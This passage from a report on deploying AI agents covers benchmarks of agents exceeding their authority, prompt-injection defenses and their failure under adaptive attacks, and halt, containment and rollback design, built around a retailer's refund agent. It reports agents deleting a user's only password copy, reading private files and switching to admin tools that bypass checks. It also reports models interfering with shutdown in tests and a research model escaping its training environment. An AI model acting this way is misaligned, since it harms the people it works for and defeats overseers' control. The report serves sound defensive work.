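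The third row compares 87 pairs of tasks that differ in the kind of pressure on the agent. Ordinary pressures include a vague instruction, a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, and an urgent-looking item next to the one the user asked about. For the refund agent, an ordinary pressure might be a customer who truthfully explains that they missed the return deadline because they were in hospital. Agents gave way to such pressures more often than to injected commands. Injection is not necessarily the smaller risk, though, because an attacker chooses the most damaging action and can repeat whatever works.

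Agents overstepped their authority in 19.1% of the runs they completed, almost exactly the overall rate, so finishing the task didn't indicate that an agent had stayed within its limits. Some agents also overstepped without finishing the task. A user asked one agent to find a quarterly target in its workspace, and it searched the home directory outside that workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

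The 19.2% rate doesn't measure how often agents would overstep in real work, because nobody knows how often real work contains the kind of temptation built into these tasks. An agent that handled 10,000 refund cases a month and gave way to temptation 19.2% of the time would overstep in about 19 cases a month if one case in 100 contained a temptation, and in 960 if half did. The rate could also be too low for the tasks themselves, because the judge counted only the unauthorized actions on each task's list.

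The runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns. Zhang and colleagues point out that failures that develop over days or across repeated sessions may not appear in such short runs. For example, an agent that slowly fills its memory with exceptions to the returns policy would look fine in a five-minute test.

### Whether asking first helps

The last row of the table is an association, because the agents themselves chose whether to consult the user. They did so in 31.8% of runs, with Claude Sonnet 5 asking most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). After the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work, the odds of overstepping were still about 40% lower in runs where the agent asked. But that adjustment doesn't cover differences between individual tasks. Agents may ask mainly when a boundary is easy to notice, and they might have behaved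 well on those tasks anyway.

The simulated user was also unusually dependable. It answered whenever the agent contacted it and had instructions to refuse anything outside the original request, which a tired employee might approve. Even if asking caused the whole difference, agents that asked still overstepped in one run out of seven.

The retailer could answer the question for its own agent by running the same claims twice, with and without a rule that the agent must check with an employee before any unusual step.

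*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models ask when they should. It has 156 short scenarios, most of them paired with another that differs in one respect. In one pair, the user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder", and the scenarios differ in whether the agent would move a thumbnail to the trash or delete it permanently. The model can act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

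Ten models first judged proposed actions in a set of scenarios, then got 48 of those scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked the user less often when it was doing the work. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. The two settings differed in several ways, including that the models no longer saw a proposed action, so Pochampally can't say what caused the drop. A deployer should still distrust any assurance based on asking a model what it would do.

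Written rules made a large difference. When a policy stated exactly when to act and when to ask, three models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, made the right choice at least 97% of the time. They also made no mistakes on 17 decisions adapted from τ-bench's retail tasks. This is encouraging for the refund agent, because the retailer can write down its procedure. But most of these cases were short and synthetic, so they don't show that written rules would work against an attacker.

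The wording of an agent's question also affects whether the agent acts on the answer. When agents asked a simple permission question and got a plain "yes", they went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. When the question offered an alternative, they went ahead only 65% of the time, probably because "yes" didn't answer it. The refund agent should therefore ask employees to approve or reject one action with one amount.

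The ambiguous scenarios have a weak standard for what counts as right. Three computer science students labeled them, and all three agreed on only 79 of the 156.

### Coding agents that do more than the user asked

Coding agents often have wide access to a developer's computer, so they can do serious damage when they overstep. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested four agents on 500 harmless requests in about 7,500 runs. One request was to tidy a folder that contained two junk files, two project files and an old file holding the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

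How often agents overstepped their authority depended more on the harness than on the model. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. The extra caution did not obviously reduce task completion, since OpenHands had the highest completion rate at 74.8%, although its figures leave out runs that timed out.

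Zhang and colleagues found no comparable effect. Their three harnesses, including OpenHands, had averages between 18.1% and 19.7%. The tasks, models and settings all differed between the studies, so the effect most likely comes from how a harness is configured and what it is asked to do. Deployers need to test the configuration they will use rather than rely on a harness's reputation.

Qu and colleagues also tested the effect of stating in the prompt what the user has and hasn't agreed to. In a pilot with 76 scenarios, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overstepped 17.1% of the time without this statement and never with it. But the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points in the full benchmark, where other features of the scenarios also varied. Stating the limits in the prompt takes little effort and probably helps a little.

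If the retailer's test prompts list the forbidden actions but its live prompts don't, the agent will look better in the test than it is.

The measured rates may be somewhat too high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the ones the automatic judge had flagged were acceptable, all in one category of scenario. A related benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behavior in 19.51% of harmless coding tasks. This is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2%, but the similarity means little because *SNARE*'s scenarios are also designed to bring the behavior out.

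### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

An agent permitted to use several tools may also pick one with far more power than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 tasks, each with six tools. Three tools had narrow permissions and three had broad ones, and any one of the six could complete the task alone. The narrow tools returned a temporary error the first time the agent called them.

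Six of the 11 models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Agents often used broad tools because of errors. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only five tasks. It used a broad tool in another 13 after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 after trying two. In one case, a small model was enrolling a student in a course when the normal tool returned a "temporarily unavailable" error. Instead of trying again, the model used an administrator's tool that bypassed every check.

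Yang and colleagues told models to prefer narrow tools and to retry before moving to a broader one. This reduced unnecessary use of broad tools, but the effect weakened after the narrow tools had failed, when it was most needed. Training on examples of the desired behavior, followed by reinforcement learning, worked better. It lowered the rate of unnecessary use to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B and 18.9% for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, with little loss on general tests.

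One ordinary safety training method cut the harmfulness score of another small model from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training a model to refuse harmful requests evidently does not teach it to choose the narrowest tool for harmless ones.

Even the best of these trained models chose a broad tool in nearly one task in five. If the refund agent had a second tool that could adjust any customer's balance, a timeout in the refund tool might make it switch. Removing the second tool eliminates that risk, costs nothing and needs no training. If an agent needs both tools, the retailer should check whether the agent switches when the retailer makes tools fail on purpose.

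### What enforced limits achieve

*AgentDojo* (2024), a set of standard tasks and injected attacks, is the usual test for systems that enforce permissions outside the model. The two main measures are the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and how many of the user's own tasks the agent still completes.

Progent checks each of an agent's tool calls against written rules. In tests by Shi and colleagues with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. These tests assumed a careless user who approved every request for wider permissions. When a careful person reviewed the rules for AgentDojo instead, no attack succeeded. Models that already resist attacks better gain less from Progent. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the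 time without it and 0.5% with it.

Shi and colleagues report that agents with Progent completed about as many tasks as without it. Muruaga reran Progent with handwritten policies and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and also saw no successful attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did without any protection. Its completion rate fell from 68.8% to 59.7% on banking tasks and from 96.2% to 88.5% on office tasks.

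**Forbidden combinations.** A test shows little about the limits placed on an agent if the model itself resists most attacks. Muruaga therefore inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. With the rules against dangerous combinations and the system's other checks in force, 18 of the 609 attacks succeeded, and none stole data. In 14 of the 18, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as creating a calendar event. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a similar set-up, in which a script plays the attacker and can reach only the functions that the task needs.

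In another of Muruaga's tests, 60.4% of 510 attacks that aimed to do harm directly still succeeded, because each needed only one permitted action with the wrong inputs. The refund agent's policy relies mainly on rules about amounts and recipients because rules about combinations can't replace them.

This protection reduced the share of tasks completed by 13.9 points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human approved those actions. With approval, the loss was zero on travel bookings and 13 points on workplace chat.

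**Isolating untrusted text.** Prompt Flow Integrity, which keeps untrusted text away from the agent that holds the permissions, had the clearest security result but the largest drop in task completion. Kim and colleagues tested it against attacks that plant false data as well as attacks that inject commands. With GPT-4o, at least one kind of attack succeeded on 81.4% of tasks for an ordinary agent and on none for the protected one. The ordinary agent also happened to complete 81.4% of its tasks, while the protected one completed 61.9%. Most of the lost tasks that the researchers examined failed because the model mishandled the labels that stand in for untrusted text. All the models dated from 2024, and newer ones may handle the labels better. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL, which works on a similar principle, also affects task completion and requires changes to the agent's internal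 design.

The figure of zero successful attacks also depends on users, because Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the system warned the user, whatever the user then did. The system gave about 1.5 warnings per task. With the refund agent's volume of tasks, that rate would give employees 14,900 warnings a month to handle. At $2 each, they would cost $29,800, more than reviewing every refund.

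Simple rules can also block legitimate work. In a small test described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of permitted calls cut task completion from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Neither of the two models had fallen for any of the attacks without the list, so the list could not reduce the number of successful attacks, though it did block seven tool calls that the attacker wanted and the models had attempted. With only 20 cases per condition, the size of the drop in task completion is very uncertain.

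| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it | Tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, tested by Shi and colleagues | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, banking tasks, rerun by Muruaga | 0% with it | 68.8%, 59.7% |
| Forbidden combinations and approvals, banking tasks, Muruaga | No money stolen with it | 68.8%, 58.8% |
| Prompt Flow Integrity, Kim and colleagues | 81.4%, 0% | 81.4%, 61.9% |
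| Strict list of calls, *aiAuthZ* | 0%, 0% | 100%, 80% |

The rows come from different models, attacks and versions of the tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Across the rows, strong limits nearly eliminate the attacks they were designed for, and most reduce task completion by between a few points and 20 points.

The retailer should lose fewer correct decisions, because refund cases are more alike than the tasks in AgentDojo. Its policy is ordinary code, so it can easily measure the loss by running last year's 10,000 test claims through the policy and counting the correct decisions that the rules would have blocked. If the loss were 8.6%, employees would handle 860 more cases a month, at a cost of $1,720. The earlier estimate was 3%, or $600.

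### Checks that rely on another model

A second model can inspect incoming text for attacks, or decide whether a tool call looks acceptable. This approach needs no detailed rules, so it suits open-ended agents. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier of this kind takes over permission decisions. Qu and colleagues ran their agents with such permission gates off, so the 27.7% for Claude Code doesn't apply to auto mode.

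All three detectors that Shi and colleagues tested on AgentDojo raised many false alarms and missed many attacks. The researchers suggest that the detectors had learned to recognize only the kinds of attack in their training data.

*AutoDojo* (2026) reports results for a filter, PIGuard, used with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which had succeeded less than 10% of the time without it. But it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, a larger drop than any in the table. When software generated new attacks, 8.2% succeeded despite the filter, a higher rate than that of the fixed attacks with no filter.

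**Attackers who adapt.** That last result is a reason to be cautious about any attack success rate measured with a fixed set of attacks, because real attackers see what fails and change it. Muruaga cites a much larger trial, the Gray Swan IPI Arena, with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Limits enforced by ordinary code are less exposed to adaptive attackers, since clever wording doesn't change the amount in a refund request. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks aimed at Progent itself, including instructions to the model that writes its policies, and attacks succeeded only slightly more often. The researchers designed these attacks themselves, and a determined outsider might think of better ones.

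How much the user leaves the agent to decide also affects how often attacks succeed. In *AutoDojo*, generated attacks on unprotected banking agents succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the user fully specified the request. The refund agent's fixed procedure is therefore a security measure as well as a way to keep decisions consistent.

A deployer needs to know both error rates of a model that approves tool calls. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of unauthorized refund requests and wrongly blocks 1% of proper ones. If ten of the month's 10,000 requests are unauthorized, it stops nine of them. It also blocks about 100 proper requests, so employees would review 109 cases at a cost of $218. That is a good price for catching occasional overstepping but a poor one for stopping a fraudster, who can search for requests the classifier misses.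 The classifier therefore makes sense as an addition to the $100 cap and the other fixed limits, but not as a substitute.

### Testing a deployer's own limits

No benchmark includes the retailer's order system, so none can test whether the agent's limits work there. Knovel Engineering's test for City Developments, a Singapore property company, is a good one to copy. It used seven accounts across four data domains and compared the agent's answers to restricted users with its answers to authorized ones.

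Comparing the agent's replies with the true answer helps catch indirect leaks, which a tester who doesn't know that answer could easily miss. For example, an agent that refuses to give a hotel's quarterly revenue might still reveal it by answering whether revenue was above a certain figure, or how it compared with last year.

The retailer could do the same in five steps:

1. Create test customers who resemble the difficult cases, such as two people at one address, a customer with a common name and someone who has changed email address.
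2. Give each one an order for something that nobody else has bought, so that any mention of it to another customer is clearly a leak.
3. Write down which test customer may see which orders, and what the agent should do with each request.
4. Log in as each customer and ask for another's details, first directly ("Where is my neighbor's parcel?") and then indirectly ("Has anyone else at my address returned a kettle this month?").
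5. Repeat the test with tool calls in place of questions. An engineer sends the order and payment systems the requests that a hijacked agent might send, such as a refund of $101, a second refund on the same order or a lookup of a stranger's purchase.

The fifth step doesn't involve the model, so its results don't depend on luck or wording. If the payment system refuses a $101 refund, it will keep refusing it unless someone changes the code or the settings. The retailer can run these checks automatically after every change. In step four, a hundred refusals don't rule out a leak on the next attempt, so the retailer should keep adding new questions, preferably from people who didn't help build the agent.

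## How to stop and contain an agent that misbehaves

A cap of $100 per refund doesn't stop a faulty agent from paying a thousand refunds of $99. Someone then has to halt the agent so that it takes no further action. Halting takes time, so the retailer also needs containment, meaning limits that keep the damage small even if nobody halts the agent in time.

### The parts of a halt

A halt has to block new tool calls at a point outside the agent. The retailer's payment, order and email systems should each reject the agent's requests as soon as someone orders a halt. Typing an instruction to stop into the agent's context may not work, because the model has to interpret it, and some models have interfered with shutdown in tests.

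The retailer also has to revoke the agent's credentials, in case a copy is in use somewhere the block doesn't cover. The payment system needs to check for revocation on every request. If it checks only whether a credential has expired, even a 15-minute credential can keep working for 15 minutes after the retailer revokes it. At two $100 refunds a second, that would cost $180,000.

Stopping an agent also means stopping anything it has started. It may have passed work to sub-agents, scheduled a job or left a program running in a sandbox, and all of these can continue after the agent stops. If the refund agent had scheduled a job to retry failed payments at midnight, the payments would resume after everyone had gone home. Leftover work is much easier to find if every sub-agent, job and tool call is labelled with the number of the run that started it.

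Some actions will already be under way when the retailer stops the agent. The agent may have requested a $35 refund without yet receiving a confirmation, so its log doesn't show whether the customer got the money. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats an agent's task as a transaction. After a crash, the system resends an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, and it leaves partly completed commands for a person to review. The retailer can do the same if every refund has a unique number. The payment system can then recognise a repeated request, and an employee can compare the agent's log with the payment records.

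### Immediate cut, controlled stop or pause

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. They apply quite well to agents if access to tools is treated as the equivalent of electrical power.

| Category | What happens to the machine | What would happen to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0: immediate cut | It loses power at once | Every system refuses its calls, even in the middle of a case |
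| 1: controlled stop | It comes to rest under power, then loses power | It closes the current case, takes no new ones, then loses its access |
| 2: pause | It comes to rest but keeps its power | It keeps its context and access, and waits while an employee looks at the case |

Cutting the agent's access immediately is safest when any further action may do harm, but it leaves work half done. A customer might already have an email promising a refund that the agent never paid. A controlled stop avoids this by closing the case first, but only if the software still works well enough to do so. The retailer should use ordinary code rather than the model to close the case, and should cut all access after a minute even if the code hasn't finished.

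Pausing an agent is useful when many alarms are false, because a pause is easy to reverse. For agents that work for long periods, OpenAI describes a monitor that reviews the whole session for signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. But a paused agent keeps its access, just as a machine keeps its power after a category 2 stop, which is why the machinery standard doesn't accept category 2 as an emergency stop. The retailer could pause the agent over one odd claim, but should cut its access at once if it suspects fraud or a data leak.

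A halted agent should stay off until its owner has found the cause of the misbehavior. Otherwise, software that automatically restarts crashed programs could bring the agent back within seconds. Many electric motors have a similar safeguard, a starter that stays off after a power cut until someone presses a button, so the machine can't start unexpectedly when the power returns.

### Automatic triggers

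A runaway agent may go unnoticed for several minutes, or all night if nobody is on duty, so some events should halt it automatically. The settings below are illustrative, except for the $15,000 limit, which comes from the retailer's policy.

| Trigger | Setting | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | $15,000 a day | No more refunds until an employee has checked the day's payments |
| Rate limit | Two refunds a minute | The payment system refuses the excess and halts the agent if the excess lasts a minute |
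| Repeated failures | Five refused or failed tool calls in one case | That case pauses and goes to an employee |
| Loss of contact | No signal from the supervising system for 30 seconds | All payments stop |

The agent normally gets a claim about every four minutes, so two refunds a minute is more than eight times its usual pace, which leaves room for busy periods. Repeated failures may mean that a tool has broken or that the agent is trying different ways to get around a limit.

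These triggers detect unusual activity, not wrong decisions. An agent that refused one valid claim in ten while working at its usual pace would set off none of them. The retailer can find that fault only by reviewing a sample of decisions.

The supervising system, which watches the agent and passes on orders to halt, can crash. To guard against this, the supervisor could repeatedly issue permits that each last 30 seconds, and the payment system would refuse any payment without a current one. If the supervisor crashes or loses its connection, the last permit expires and payments stop. The supervisor can also halt payments within 30 seconds by issuing no new permits. Shorter permits would make halts faster but would also make brief network problems more likely to interrupt the agent.

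Denying by default makes sense for refunds because a false halt costs little. The agent handles about 14 claims an hour, and having employees decide them instead would cost $28. If a real fault could use up the whole $15,000 daily limit in an hour, halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above about one in 500.

Some agents need a fallback that takes over when they are stopped. If an agent controls a hospital's ventilation, for example, the fallback could be a fixed setting that keeps the air moving. Attackers can exploit a stop trigger that is too sensitive. If five failures in one case halted the whole agent, anyone could shut down the retailer's refunds by submitting nonsense. Five failures should therefore pause only the case concerned.

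### How much an agent can lose before it stops

The most an agent can lose before it stops is

loss = actions per second × (seconds to detect + seconds to halt) × cap per action.

Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay two $100 refunds a second, and the $100 cap on each refund is the only limit in force. Someone notices after 300 seconds, and stopping the agent takes another 35 seconds. The loss is 2 × 335 × $100 = $67,000. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

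| Safeguard | What it reduces | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | $67,000 |
| Halt in 1 second instead of 35 | Time to halt | $60,200 |
| Cap of $50 instead of $100 | Cap per action | $33,500 |
| Daily limit of $15,000 | The total | $15,000 |
| Automatic alarm after 10 seconds instead of 300 | Time to detect | $9,000 |
| Rate limit of two refunds a minute | Actions per second | About $1,100 |
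| Ten-minute hold before each payment | Actions that take effect before the halt | $0 |

A faster halt helps least here because detection accounts for 300 of the 335 seconds. The daily limit would stop the payments after 75 seconds, well before anyone noticed the fault. The ten-minute hold prevents the whole loss, but only if the halt also cancels the waiting payments.

The formula needs a cap on what one action can do, because a single tool call can have large effects. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent runs a cleanup command that stays inside its permitted workspace but would delete many files. A limit on calls per second would not stop that command, so the retailer should count refunds paid or records changed instead of calls.

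Halting an agent after a harmful action can't prevent the loss from that action. Once a dangerous person has read a customer's address, cutting off the agent's email can't undo the disclosure. An agent's first tool call could wrongly delete an account and cost $2,000. Such actions need to be prevented through permission limits, human approval or a delay long enough for someone to cancel them.

### OpenAI's halt system and training pauses

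OpenAI developed its current halt system during a year in which it twice paused the training of its models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It did so because of a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

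OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within the next 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as generating the output it monitors.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an external chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, an alert came within 15 minutes and a human acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model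 training environment*, from October, describes the offline environment in which the company resumed training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that the system tracks every research job that runs a model, and that model output also stops if the system itself goes down.

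凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI uses a monitoring model to check the reasoning and actions of a model under test. If the monitor finds a serious problem, it can pause the job and send the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model refuses if the job no longer has permission. This refusal can come up to 35 seconds late because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them afresh for each request. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

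The 35 seconds start only after the decision to halt, whether a person or the monitor makes it. If the August time limits applied in full, up to an hour could pass before that decision. A refund agent paying $200 a second would lose up to $720,000 in that time and another $7,000 during the halt. Letting the monitor pause a job directly should therefore save far more than shortening the 35 seconds.

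Control Room also works by cutting off the model, which stops the agent from choosing new actions. But a program the agent has already started may not need the model and could keep running. A retailer that rents its model from a vendor may also not be able to cut it off at that level. The retailer can instead refuse tool calls in its own systems, which also stops any program still running that uses those tools.

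### Knight Capital and the trading rules

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it couldn't stop a faulty program quickly. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, Knight had left an unused function in the software that sent its orders to the market, then installed new code incorrectly. Some orders triggered the old function, and the software could no longer detect when it had filled an order. It sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212.

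That is about 1,500 orders a second, at an average loss of roughly $115 each, which is close to the cap on one refund. Limiting the size of each order would probably have helped little, because the damage came from the number of orders. If the loss had built up evenly, it would have grown by about $170,000 a second, and a halt that took 35 seconds would still have let about $6 million be lost.

Knight's risk-monitoring tool wasn't connected to order entry, so exceeding a preset limit didn't stop any orders, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The software kept trading while technical staff looked for the fault. Finance Magnates reports that the regulator also found Knight lacked written procedures to guide employees through a serious incident. The retailer's procedure should tell whoever is on duty to halt the agent before looking for the cause.

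Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market-access rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the rule requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset limits on total credit and capital. These controls contain the loss even if nobody intervenes. The retailer's equivalents are a payment system that refuses duplicate refunds and a daily limit that stops payments instead of only raising an alarm.

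Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to have "kill functionality". Under the UK's copy of the text, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm with one faulty algorithm might have to cancel everything. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, addresses whether one button has to cancel every order in every type of asset, and restates the requirement as the ability to pull any or all outstanding orders at once. This is much more specific than the EU AI Act, which requires that high-risk systems can be stopped but doesn't say how quickly.

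The trading rules don't fully apply to an agent. Orders on an exchange have a standard form, and the exchange can cancel any that are still waiting. An agent's actions go through several systems, so the retailer has to build a way to cancel them in each one. A halt also doesn't undo trades that have already been executed. According to the SEC's order against Knight, when its trading orders stopped, the firm owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own.

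### Undoing what the agent did

Rollback means restoring a system to its state before the agent changed it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between the agent's context, which is always recoverable because software can delete the latest part of the text, and the outside world, which is only partly recoverable, depending on what the agent did there.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes. The last column gives examples for a retailer.

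| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing | Looking up an order |
| R1: restorable | Putting back the saved earlier state | Editing an internal note that no outsider has seen |
| R2: compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Booking a courier with a $3 cancellation fee |
| R3: hard to recover | A person's help, or effort with no clear limit | Paying a refund that the customer may not return |
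| R4: irreversible | No recovery possible | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger |

They applied these classes to 536 tools that agents can connect to. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 (57%) as irreversible. These ratings are drafts. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with an AI's suggestions, agreed with only half, and usually rated the rest as harder to undo, so the share of irreversible tools could be higher than 57%. This figure describes a selection of tools and doesn't measure how often agents use them.

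A tool's own description is an unreliable guide. MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but has no label for actions that can be compensated for at a cost. Classes based on these labels differed from the draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools.

Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should never take R4 actions by itself. Applied strictly, this rule would require an employee to approve every email to a customer, because nobody can recall a message after the customer has read it. Yet most refund emails are harmless, even though they are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi accept that checking whether an action is reversible doesn't replace assessing how severe its effects could be. The retailer should do both.

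According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the person or agent restoring it already has the authority to do so, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The first condition is easy to get wrong. In one test, text typed into a simple web form came back when the researchers reopened a closed tab in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Until someone has tried an "undo" button in the same circumstances, it is therefore weak evidence that a change can be reversed.

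Restoring an old copy can also destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, an agent edited a document and a second writer then changed it. Restoring the original erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person.

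If the retailer restored last night's copy of its order database, it would lose every genuine order placed since. It should instead reverse the agent's changes one by one, skipping any record that someone else has changed since. Waghmare and Sufi tested such a rule on a small database. The rule reversed the agent's changes even when other rows had changed, and left a row alone when someone had updated it later.

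A backup is useful only if the agent can't delete or overwrite it. The retailer should keep its backups under a separate account that the agent's credentials can't open, and keep them for longer than an error can go unnoticed. If employees audit the agent every two weeks, backups kept for only seven days could all contain the error by the time someone finds it.

**Delayed execution** is often better than rollback because it leaves nothing to undo. Customers already wait days for a card refund, so holding each one for an hour would make little difference. The system should also hold the confirmation email, or the retailer could promise a customer a refund and then cancel it.

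### Research systems for reversing agents' actions

Researchers have adapted these ideas from databases. *POLAR* (2026) describes two earlier systems. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans a task, and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of its agents' actions, and a separate undo agent uses the list to reverse them. A retailer's agent could compensate for a courier booking by cancelling it, but for an email it could only send a second email with an apology.

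Cordon delays an agent's actions until it has checked the task as a whole. It puts file changes in a private copy that only the agent can read, and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. It also records which results each action depends on. When the task is ready, Cordon checks everything together, then either applies the file changes and releases the external actions or discards them all.

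Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a system failure. It reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares to post the summary in a workplace chat channel. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but the summary may leak the key. Cordon can block the post because it has recorded that the summary came from the logs.

Researchers tested the Cordon system on 45 risky tasks using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent completed a prohibited action in all 45. Protections modeled on existing defenses stopped the action beforehand in 14 tasks, detected it afterwards in five and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon addresses, so the result shows that it works as designed but is little evidence of how it handles other attacks. Cordon also reversed a set of failed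 agent runs in a median of about four milliseconds, and the agent was able to resume work in all 15 checks.

The rollback covers only changes that are still in the private copy. Once Cordon releases an external action, it can record the action and support compensation, but can't undo it.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the agent to use when it tries again. Restoring only the context would be dangerous with the refund agent. If an operator returned it to a point before it paid the $35, the agent would have no record of the refund and might pay again. Waghmare and Sufi describe another system, ACRFence, that records irreversible actions for this reason and uses the record to restrict what a restored agent can retry.

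Systems that can undo an agent's actions are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Rollback of external actions such as payments was rarer still. The retailer may not be able to buy a product that can undo everything its agent does.

### Testing the halt

A halt is a safety function with its own failure rate. Suppose the retailer's automatic halt fails one time in ten, and the agent then runs for two and a half hours until someone stops it by hand. At $200 a second, a failed halt would cost $1.8 million, compared with $67,000 for one that works. The average loss per runaway would be about $240,000, three-quarters of it from failed halts. Reducing the failure rate to one in 100 would lower the average to about $84,000.

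IEC 61508's least demanding level requires a rarely used safety function to fail less than one time in ten. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 29 drills without a failure. That would take more than seven years with quarterly drills, or a month with automated nightly drills. Ten months of nightly drills without a failure could show, with the same confidence, that the function fails less than one time in 100.

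The retailer can run these drills in a copy of its systems that moves no real money:

1. Have a simple script request two refunds a second through the agent's account, and record when each trigger responds.
2. Order a halt in the middle of a case, and count the tool calls that still get through.
3. Leave a sub-agent and a scheduled job running, and check that both stop.
4. Crash the supervising system, and check that payments stop without it.
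5. Restore service, and check that the agent stays off until its owner restarts it.
6. Have an employee work out from the records which refunds went through.

The script in the first step is better than a real agent because it behaves the same way every time. Nightly drills can miss faults that appear only under heavy load, so the retailer should also run some drills with many cases open at once. The EU's trading regulation requires firms to assess themselves every year and to stress-test their systems, which is a reasonable minimum for any agent that can spend money.

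The retailer could also arrange a backup for the halt button, such as phoning its payment provider to suspend all refunds. This helps only if the two don't fail together. If staff need the same login system to use the button and to look up the provider's emergency number, one fault could disable both.

People also need to practice halting the agent. Some drills should take place at night or on a Sunday, and whoever answers the alarm must be able to halt the agent without asking a manager. The retailer can also occasionally halt the live agent for ten minutes, which would delay two or three claims at the usual pace.

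## What deployed agents have done: usage data, staged rollouts and incidents

A drill shows whether the retailer can halt its agent, but not how often it will need to. Evidence on that has to come from deployed agents. The most useful records give the total number of runs or actions, not only the number that went wrong.

### How much freedom users give their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with agents that other companies run on Claude.

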